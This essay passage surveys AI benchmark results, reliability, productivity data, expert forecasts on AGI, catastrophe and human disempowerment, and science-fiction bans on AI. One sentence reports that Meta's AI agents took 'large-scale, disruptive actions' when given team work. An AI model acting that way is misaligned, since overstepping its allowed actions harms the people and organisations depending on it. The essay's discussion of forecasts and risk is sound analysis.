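The same models that beat doctors at diagnosis can miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of several mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total.

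The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but passed only 86% of families on average. Small differences on one try become large when consistency counts:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times | All 16: mathematics and rule-following | All 16: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
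| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did better because it tends to fail the same questions every time. Users may still struggle to work around these failures, because success on one question is a poor guarantee of success on a nearly identical one. In most of the families where a top model failed at all, it failed only one of the four versions.

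Visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. Longer reasoning does little to fix them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on vision only from 67% to 70%, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, and part of that still holds. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

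These figures understate how well the models do in ordinary use, because a question was kept only if some model had already got it wrong. People correctly answered 91% of the final questions they saw, less than the top models scored on a single try. When asked about an event that never happened, three people out of four named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer sixteen times in a row, so nobody knows how far people's scores would have fallen by the same standard.

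A machine can also be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that opponents can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find mistakes in the play of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It revealed that KataGo could miss a threat to a large ring of its own stones. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. People may have a lasting use as a check on rare failures like this one, even in fields where their routine advice is no longer useful.

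Reliability matters most in long jobs. If a job takes 100 steps and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error in only 37% of attempts. Machines, like people, can check their work and fix mistakes, so an error doesn't always ruin a real job. Still, the way errors accumulate helps explain why a model with nearly perfect scores on short questions can fail at half of the jobs that take an afternoon.

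### Research and mathematics

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents used by the company's staff completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

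A company's report on its own product deserves some suspicion, though a failure rate of 54% does little to promote the product. A more serious problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, the doubling understates the progress, but if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the doubling overstates it.

If tasks like these filled a researcher's whole week, and the agents did 46% of them without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher could get through at most 1 / (1 − 0.46), or 1.85, times as much work. If such tasks filled half the week, the limit would be 1.3 times. OpenAI had warned in September that bottlenecks would probably make the pace of research lag behind measures like these. It also said that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

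METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. By early 2026, METR's estimate for the best model had passed ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of its test tasks were that long. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about an hour. Stronger models have come out since.

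AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of ten unpublished research problems, short of what top mathematicians could do. By the end of November, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859, had been proved with AI. Kelly and colleagues also cite a proof of a more general form of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

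People still have a part in such work. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) describes a team of AI agents working under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. It is hard to tell how much the guidance contributed. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, since a computer can easily check a proof, unlike a foreign policy, and a model can practise against that check millions of times.

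### Robots

Robots do only a small share of the world's physical work. The International Federation of Robotics reports that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation at the end of 2024, or about one for every 800 workers worldwide. Most are arms that repeat the same movements in spaces arranged for them. Humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories, shows and trials.

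Driverless taxis are the best example of machines coping with an unpredictable physical setting. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in early 2026. Uber's drivers and couriers complete that many trips about every fifteen minutes.

Robots lag partly because they have few examples to learn from. The internet supplied language models with trillions of words, but it had no comparable record of physical details such as how much force it takes to fold a shirt. The weakness in vision also holds robots back, and their mistakes are more serious, because a robot that drops a patient can't undo the harm the way a language model can rewrite a bad paragraph. If Jones and Tonetti are right that about half of all pay goes to work someone could do remotely, then automating the other half depends largely on machines that are still at an early stage of development.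 The lag could end quickly if robots mainly need better software, but cheap, durable hands may take longer to develop.

### The economy so far

Machines are proving famous theorems, but American productivity growth is close to its average since the Second World War. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles every 33 years.

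Workers' share of income looks less ordinary. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the labour share of about 64% in Jones and Tonetti's model. The employees' share was around 58% in 1970, and most of the decline happened before chatbots were widely used. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, as well as machines. AI may now be adding to the decline by replacing workers and by sending large profits to chipmakers, but the overall share doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

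The evidence on individual occupations is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news relevant to old predictions about AI, lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in the fields most affected by AI. It also lists a report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them, although Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training new ones. Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and use AI agents, but dropped the plans after the agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions".

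### Three explanations for the gap

The most familiar explanation is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did speed up after 1995, for about ten years. Electricity took longer to have its effect. Paul David (1990) showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they put a motor on each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

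Hospitals may have capable AI models before they know how to use them well. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York health system, told TechSpot that the o1 model was "possibly ready for prime time" but that how to introduce it in ways that improve care was an open question. If such delays fully explain why AI has not yet made economic growth much faster, that faster growth should follow within a decade or two, even if models stop improving now.

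Another explanation is weak links, meaning that output depends on the tasks machines still do badly. Radiologists also talk to patients and carry out procedures, so a machine that reads scans perfectly does only part of the job. OpenAI's own figures fit this pattern on a small scale, because quick checks on a training run are of limited use if the code still needs a person. If so, growth will pick up only as machines become able to do the last of these tasks, and the pay of the people who do them should hold up well until then. The falling share of income going to employees fits poorly with the prediction about pay, though a national total can hide high pay for people who do bottleneck tasks in particular trades.

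Or the statistics may miss what AI does. Gross domestic product counts what people pay for, so a free answer that saves someone a lawyer's fee can lower measured output. Economists proposed the same explanation when productivity growth slowed after 2004. Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found that to explain the slowdown, the uncounted benefits of digital products would have had to be far larger than any plausible estimate. The same is probably true today, although the uncounted benefits are growing.

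People can also overestimate AI's usefulness. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

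Delay and weak links probably explain most of the gap. They overlap, since much of the delay comes from finding ways round the weak links. Both explanations are compatible with the machines being as able as the tests suggest. They lead to different predictions for the next thirty years, and a few more years of productivity data would help to decide between them.

### From present systems to later centuries

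The successes of present AI systems are stronger evidence about the year 2400 than their failures. A machine that proves one great theorem permanently refutes the idea that such work needs a brain, while a failure shows only what one design could not do on one date. The bots' score rose from −20 to about zero in little more than a year, and it would be rash to assume that machines will still fail at counting coffee mugs centuries from now. Present systems therefore make high machine ability in the far future very plausible, at least for mental work. The evidence for physical work is thinner and rests more on the general argument that bodies, like brains, are made of ordinary matter.

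The performance of present systems does not establish who will hold which role in the future. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, but they work with agents that fail at more than half of the longer tasks, and we cannot test by experiment whether people would keep choosing if the agents rarely failed. Some human jobs exist because machines are unreliable, and those are likely to shrink. Others exist because the law requires a person or customers want one, which benchmarks do not measure.

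Chess is one of the few activities in which machines have been far better than people for long enough to show the effects on human participation. People no longer contribute much to the best play, but they still organise the tournaments, write the rules and ban engines from most games. The website Chess.com passed 200 million members in 2025. People could keep the game for themselves because nobody's income or safety depends on finding the best move. A country that banned AI from its hospitals or army would give up much more.

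## What experts forecast

The most detailed survey of what experts expect from AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

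### Dates for AGI

In LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters also gave 80% and chose 2047.

AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as a person and still qualify. This definition is much easier to meet than the one in Restrepo's economic model, where AGI can also farm and nurse. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting AGI directly. Experts could still be arguing about whether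 it exists years after a system met the definition.

The experts' median forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Their median estimate of the chance that it arrives this century is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, they put the chance of arrival by 2065 at 75%, which makes 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. Medians can't strictly be multiplied like this, but the error is probably small compared with the disagreement among the experts.

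The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade"; electricity is at level 8, "technology of the century"; and agriculture is at level 9, "technology of the millennium". Level 10 stands for changes as large as the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The combined chance of the top two levels has risen only slightly, from 32% in the summer of 2025 to 35%. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

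An 11% chance of a change comparable to the rise of humans within 14 years is a remarkable forecast from a panel that includes many economists and policy researchers. But a technology can have an enormous impact without taking over any decisions, as agriculture did.

### Two questions that should have one answer

Before LEAP, people mostly cited surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in 2025, but the answers predate most of the progress in reasoning models.

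AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. Their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, as VentureBeat reported. Other respondents were asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey.

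Respondents forecast full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence, although it should come no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

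Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and has found a large gap in every survey, so the gap is not due to luck. What people considered before answering probably matters. Those asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work is likely to notice more obstacles than someone who has read the words "every task". It is hard to say which approach gives the better forecast. Thinking about particular jobs brings in details that people otherwise forget, but it may also lead them to assume that today's difficulties will never be overcome.

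A smaller change of wording also shifts the dates. AI Impacts gave some people a year and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a year. The first group's answers tend to imply later dates. Each respondent supplied only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that producing one curve means fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregating the distributions, with judgement calls at both steps. A date like 2116 is well beyond the last year that people given fixed years were asked about, so for that group it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve.

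The researchers know a lot about AI, but few have a date for full automation already in mind, and most have to make one up when they receive the survey. The result includes both 2047 and 2116, so quoting only 2047 leaves out half of it.

### Growth, jobs and health

Another study in 2026 asked academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. One scenario assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the experts typically expected growth of about 4% a year by mid-century. They expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI.

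LEAP's panel was a little bolder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The panel expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 in that case, compared with 85 if progress is slow. It expected hardly any change in life satisfaction.

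These growth figures are low compared with Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, which approaches 10% by 2040. The experts would still expect more than half of American adults to be in the labour force twenty years after machines overtook people at much of their work. They may be right, either because adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or because people do the last essential tasks. They may also have started from the usual 2% growth and kept their adjustment small enough to seem reasonable, since an economist who forecasts 20% risks looking foolish.

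The study also separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about its economic effects. Disagreement about the economic effects accounted for most of the spread in forecasts. Two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can therefore still disagree about the economy of 2050, and better AI benchmarks would not settle that disagreement.

### Digital minds

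In a 2025 survey, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience). The median estimates were a 20% chance that digital minds will exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100.

Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly the number of digital minds would grow. If the first ones came early and ran on machine-learning systems, the median expert expected their total capacity for welfare, meaning how much wellbeing or suffering they could have between them, to equal that of a billion humans within five years. Measuring the total partly avoids the problem of deciding which copies count as separate minds. Three more doublings would match the capacity of everyone now alive. Derek Shiller, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, has estimated that there could be hundreds of millions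 of digital minds by 2050. The two figures need not conflict, since they measure different things and Caviola and Saad's depends on digital minds arriving early.

These forecasts of digital minds are weaker evidence than the forecasts of AGI. People who think digital minds are impossible rarely become experts on them, so the sample probably leans towards people who believe they are possible. Events also may not show who was right. A panel can check whether AI has passed an exam or taken a job, but experts could still be arguing about machine experience in 2100, much as they do today. The forecast of fast growth after the first digital mind is more solid, because it follows mainly from how easily anyone can copy a program.

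### How accurate the forecasts have been

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of its models that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was solved in November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the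 year.

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. But most of the misses are in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compared many forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines some of his comparisons with others. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics questions with checkable answers.

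| Subject | Who forecast, and when | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problem solved by AI | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
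| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the best time-horizon result was 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, while panellists were still filling in the survey, METR reported a result twice as long.

An older test gave a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, which also included shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of those had answers. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by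 2025, which it did that July. But both groups had expected too much progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

One-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. Errors seem to grow with the time span, perhaps because people extend a curve as if it were a straight line. Todd admits to having done this, expecting a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by one from 10% to 12%, when a doubling to 20% was the better guess.

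The forecasters' low estimates for the Millennium problems partly reflected the prize rules. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panellists thought this made an award by 2027, or even 2030, nearly impossible. Others wrote that such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that "entirely new architectures" would have to replace language models first. Events refuted those arguments within about a year. Similar claims that machines can't do some other kind of thinking deserve less weight now than they did in 2025, although mathematics is unusually easy for machines to practise.

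Todd thinks that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, because what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. This is generous to some of them, such as Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Company leaders also use such forecasts to raise money, and being nearly right about benchmarks does not make them reliable about unemployment. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on national output or jobs by now.

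AI abilities have recently arrived sooner than experts forecast, while their forecasts about the economy have been about right. Moving every forecast date earlier could easily overcorrect, because the change would be based on only two hectic years, and Good and Moravec predicted dates that were too early. The correction hardly matters for the year 2400.

### Who answers

People who agree to spend 44 minutes a month forecasting AI may think differently from those who decline. Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 suitable experts, of whom about 280 took part. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, but would have made up 18% of a representative sample.

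The researchers then gave more weight to underrepresented groups, and the main results barely changed. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also gave much the same answers. This is only partly reassuring, because weighting can correct for respondents' employers or ties to a movement, which the researchers can look up, but not for whether they find AI exciting. The four groups also read the same news, so their agreement is not four independent pieces of evidence.

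Experts also disagree a great deal, which average forecasts don't show. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at least 81%. On progress by 2030, one panellist called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI".

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that, on that scenario question, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to overstate it as "rapid". The institute corrected its wording after readers complained. Some of them also objected that even the "slow"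 scenario assumed a good deal of progress, which left no option for people who expected almost none.

### The year 2300 and control

Nearly all of these forecasts stop at 2100, with good reason. LEAP pays for accuracy to encourage honest answers, but today's forecasters won't be alive to be paid for a correct forecast about 2300. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether people who forecast well in the short term have different long-term views from those who don't. That might help to choose between forecasters, but it wouldn't show how accurate they are over centuries.

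The spring 2026 answers can be stretched further with some arithmetic, though the experts might not endorse the result. They imply a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 and 80% by 2100. In other words, in half of the cases where AGI has not arrived by 2065, it arrives in the next 35 years. If half of the remaining cases went the same way every 35 years, the chance of still having no AGI in 2300 would be

0.2 × 0.5^(200/35) ≈ 0.004

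or about 0.4%. If the experts instead meant that last 20% as the chance that AGI never comes, it would still be 20% in 2300. Fifty times as much doubt in one case as in the other, and nobody asked them which they meant.

Control gets even less attention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe was defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. With rapid progress, experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Both risks are serious, but neither is disempowerment, in which people lose all say over their civilisation. That could happen while people grew richer and lived to 95, and almost every number on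 LEAP's list would still look excellent.

In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups hardly moved closer after months of argument. They later tied on accuracy, so their records are no reason to prefer either figure.

AI Impacts came closest to asking about control. In 2023 it asked for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control the AI. Their median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Both questions combined extinction and disempowerment, so we cannot tell how many respondents were picturing a world in which people are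 alive and comfortable and machines make the decisions.

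## What fiction with little AI has to assume

Forecasters rarely look past 2100, but novelists have long set stories in the centuries after it. In most of these stories, people fly the starships, fight the wars and govern the planets themselves. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote several such stories, came to think they were getting harder to justify.

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create minds greater than ours within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of understanding the world would stop working beyond it. He thought writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to known science, were perhaps the first to feel the effects. When they carefully extrapolated from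 present technology, they "felt an opaque wall across the future", and even an empire confined to the solar system now seemed to belong to a time after humans.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can write convincingly about a mind much cleverer than their own. Vinge discovered this with "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a story about a chimpanzee with a computer link in its brain. *Vinge law* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. The best a writer could do was "creep up on the Singularity".

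When Vinge added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that authors had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them away from the plot. Not every story used them. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure had posthuman or transhuman characters somewhere in its background. He gave no count, so this is only a well-read author's impression.

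Each trick is an assumption about the world, and some are much easier to believe than others. Each one has to hold throughout the story's history and in every place where a failure could spread.

### A law of nature

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made intelligence depend on where in the Galaxy a mind is. The Unthinking Depths surround the centre, and even human intelligence is impossible there. The Earth is in the Slow Zone, where human minds work but superhuman ones don't, and nothing travels faster than light. The Beyond is further out, where ships can outrun light, and the Transcend is past that, where superhuman minds can exist. One such mind wakes after five billion years and absorbs millions of civilisations, while rival expeditions race to find something that can stop it. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* points out that humans are very minor players in these events.

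Vinge presented the Zones as a fictional device, not as physics. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he called them "a magical assumption" that got around the limits the Singularity puts on writers. He told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

A real law of this kind would have to set its limit just above the cleverest person, which would be a strange coincidence. Human brain size reflects things like how much food people could find and how large a head can be at birth, and nobody has found a physical limit on thought near the human level.

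Vinge mentioned two more serious arguments that machines can't think. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can reproduce. He based much of this argument on mathematics, where machines have since done some of their best work. Even if he was right about brains, engineers might one day build a device that used the same physics. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could manipulate symbols perfectly without understanding any of them. That would matter a great deal for whether digital minds are possible, but a machine can take over a job without understanding anything.

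A law like Vinge's would also fail to keep the role of machines small. It rules out minds better than ours, but it would still allow a million copies of a program as able as an ordinary engineer to work day and night in the Slow Zone.

### A ban

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, which destroyed computers and robots. Its chief commandment is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and breaking it is punishable by death. People called Mentats train themselves to do the calculating. Starship navigators take a drug, the spice melange, which lets them see far enough into the future to steer safely. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* traces the revolt's name to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed most of its machines.

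Gwern's *Dune notes* collects what Herbert himself wrote about the Jihad. People had turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, which "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* likewise describes a revolt against the ruling class that controlled the machines. Many readers now think of the Jihad as a war against murderous robots, mainly because of prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson began publishing after Herbert's death.

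Herbert's version has a more believable cause, because no machine has to turn on its makers, but its outcome is less believable. Rebels who overthrow a ruling class usually keep its palaces and army, so Herbert needed a religion to explain why these rebels didn't keep its computers.

Herbert also doesn't seem to have meant the ban as a forecast. In a 1980 guide to home computers, which Gwern quotes, he dismissed the idea of computer intelligence winning out over people as good drama that "ain't gonna happen". The ban serves a different purpose in the novel, where one character explains that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop.

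Real societies have mostly kept bans when they gave up little by doing so. In *Dune*, Herbert met that condition by inventing substitutes for computers. A ruler who has Mentats, people trained to do a computer's work, gains less from a forbidden computer than a real government would, and a pilot who can see the future doesn't need one. Without the spice, which gives pilots that foresight, any planet that broke the ban could navigate better than its neighbours.

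Even so, people in Herbert's later books keep wanting the machines back. The engineers of the planet Ix sell devices that nearly break the commandment, and some that do. Alia, a ruler who has inherited her ancestors' memories of the Jihad, still longs for a "compliant machine" to advise her. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), a young woman has a vision of a future in which seeking machines hunt down the last people in their burrows.

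The television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) has a milder and much shorter ban. Forty years before the story begins, robots called Cylons rebelled against the people who built them and could hack almost any network. The humans responded by keeping the computers on their warships separate, and the *Galactica* still has telephones with cords. /Film's *Why Some Of Battlestar Galactica's Technology Seems Unadvanced* describes an early argument in which Commander Adama, a veteran of the first war, refuses to allow a networked computer on board. Most of the fleet has relaxed the precaution by then, and the Cylons disable those ships within hours.

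Such a rule could realistically weaken in forty years, since many of the people in charge would be too young to remember the reason for it. A space fleet that can travel faster than light but has no use for clever machines is harder to accept. Ronald D. Moore, who ran the series, gave a second reason for the old equipment. Giant Freakin Robot's *Battlestar Galactica Showrunner Calls Out Star Trek?* reports that he thought technology which does all the work "tends to take the human beings out of the dramatic equation".

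### The arithmetic of a lasting ban

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban on AI has the same chance *p* of failing each year. The chance that it lasts *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody has measured *p*, so the rates in this table are only examples.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 40 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
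| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 93% | 50% |

If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it will probably last the forty years in *Battlestar Galactica* and quite possibly a century. To have an even chance of lasting the ten thousand years in *Dune*, it can have only a 0.007% chance of failing each year. That is an average of one failure in about 14,000 years, nearly three times as long as people have had writing.

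A ban is harder to keep across many planets. If a failure on any one of a thousand planets would spread to the rest, each planet's failure rate would have to be a thousand times lower still. Fast starships add to the problem, because without them a planet that broke the ban might take centuries to affect any other.

A good reply is that the yearly chance of failure need not stay the same, because a taboo can grow stronger with age. If that chance started at 1% and halved every century, the ban would have about a 13% chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost exactly the same chance of lasting ten thousand. Most of the danger would fall in the first two or three centuries, when people still remembered what the machines could do for them.

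A single power could also enforce the ban. Vinge thought that forbidding advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a strong argument when there are rivals, but a much weaker one under a world government or an emperor like the one in *Dune*. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that such a government would form and never let the ban fail, and that otherwise the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that the ban lasts a thousand years is then slightly over 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility of such a government.

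But the rate could just as well rise, as chips get cheaper and people forget the disaster that led to the ban. Enforcement is also difficult because the cheapest way to watch billions of people is with computers. Vinge's 2005 talk includes a future of "ubiquitous law enforcement" that depends on better hardware and software. A government that enforced a ban on AI this way would need to exempt its own machines, and the ban would then be most likely to fail there.

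### Machines that stay tools or servants

In *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, people remain in charge of clever machines. The computer on *Star Trek*'s *Enterprise* answers spoken questions and flies the ship on command, while the crew decide where to go. The droids of *Star Wars* talk, worry and complain, but their owners buy and sell them and can wipe their memories.

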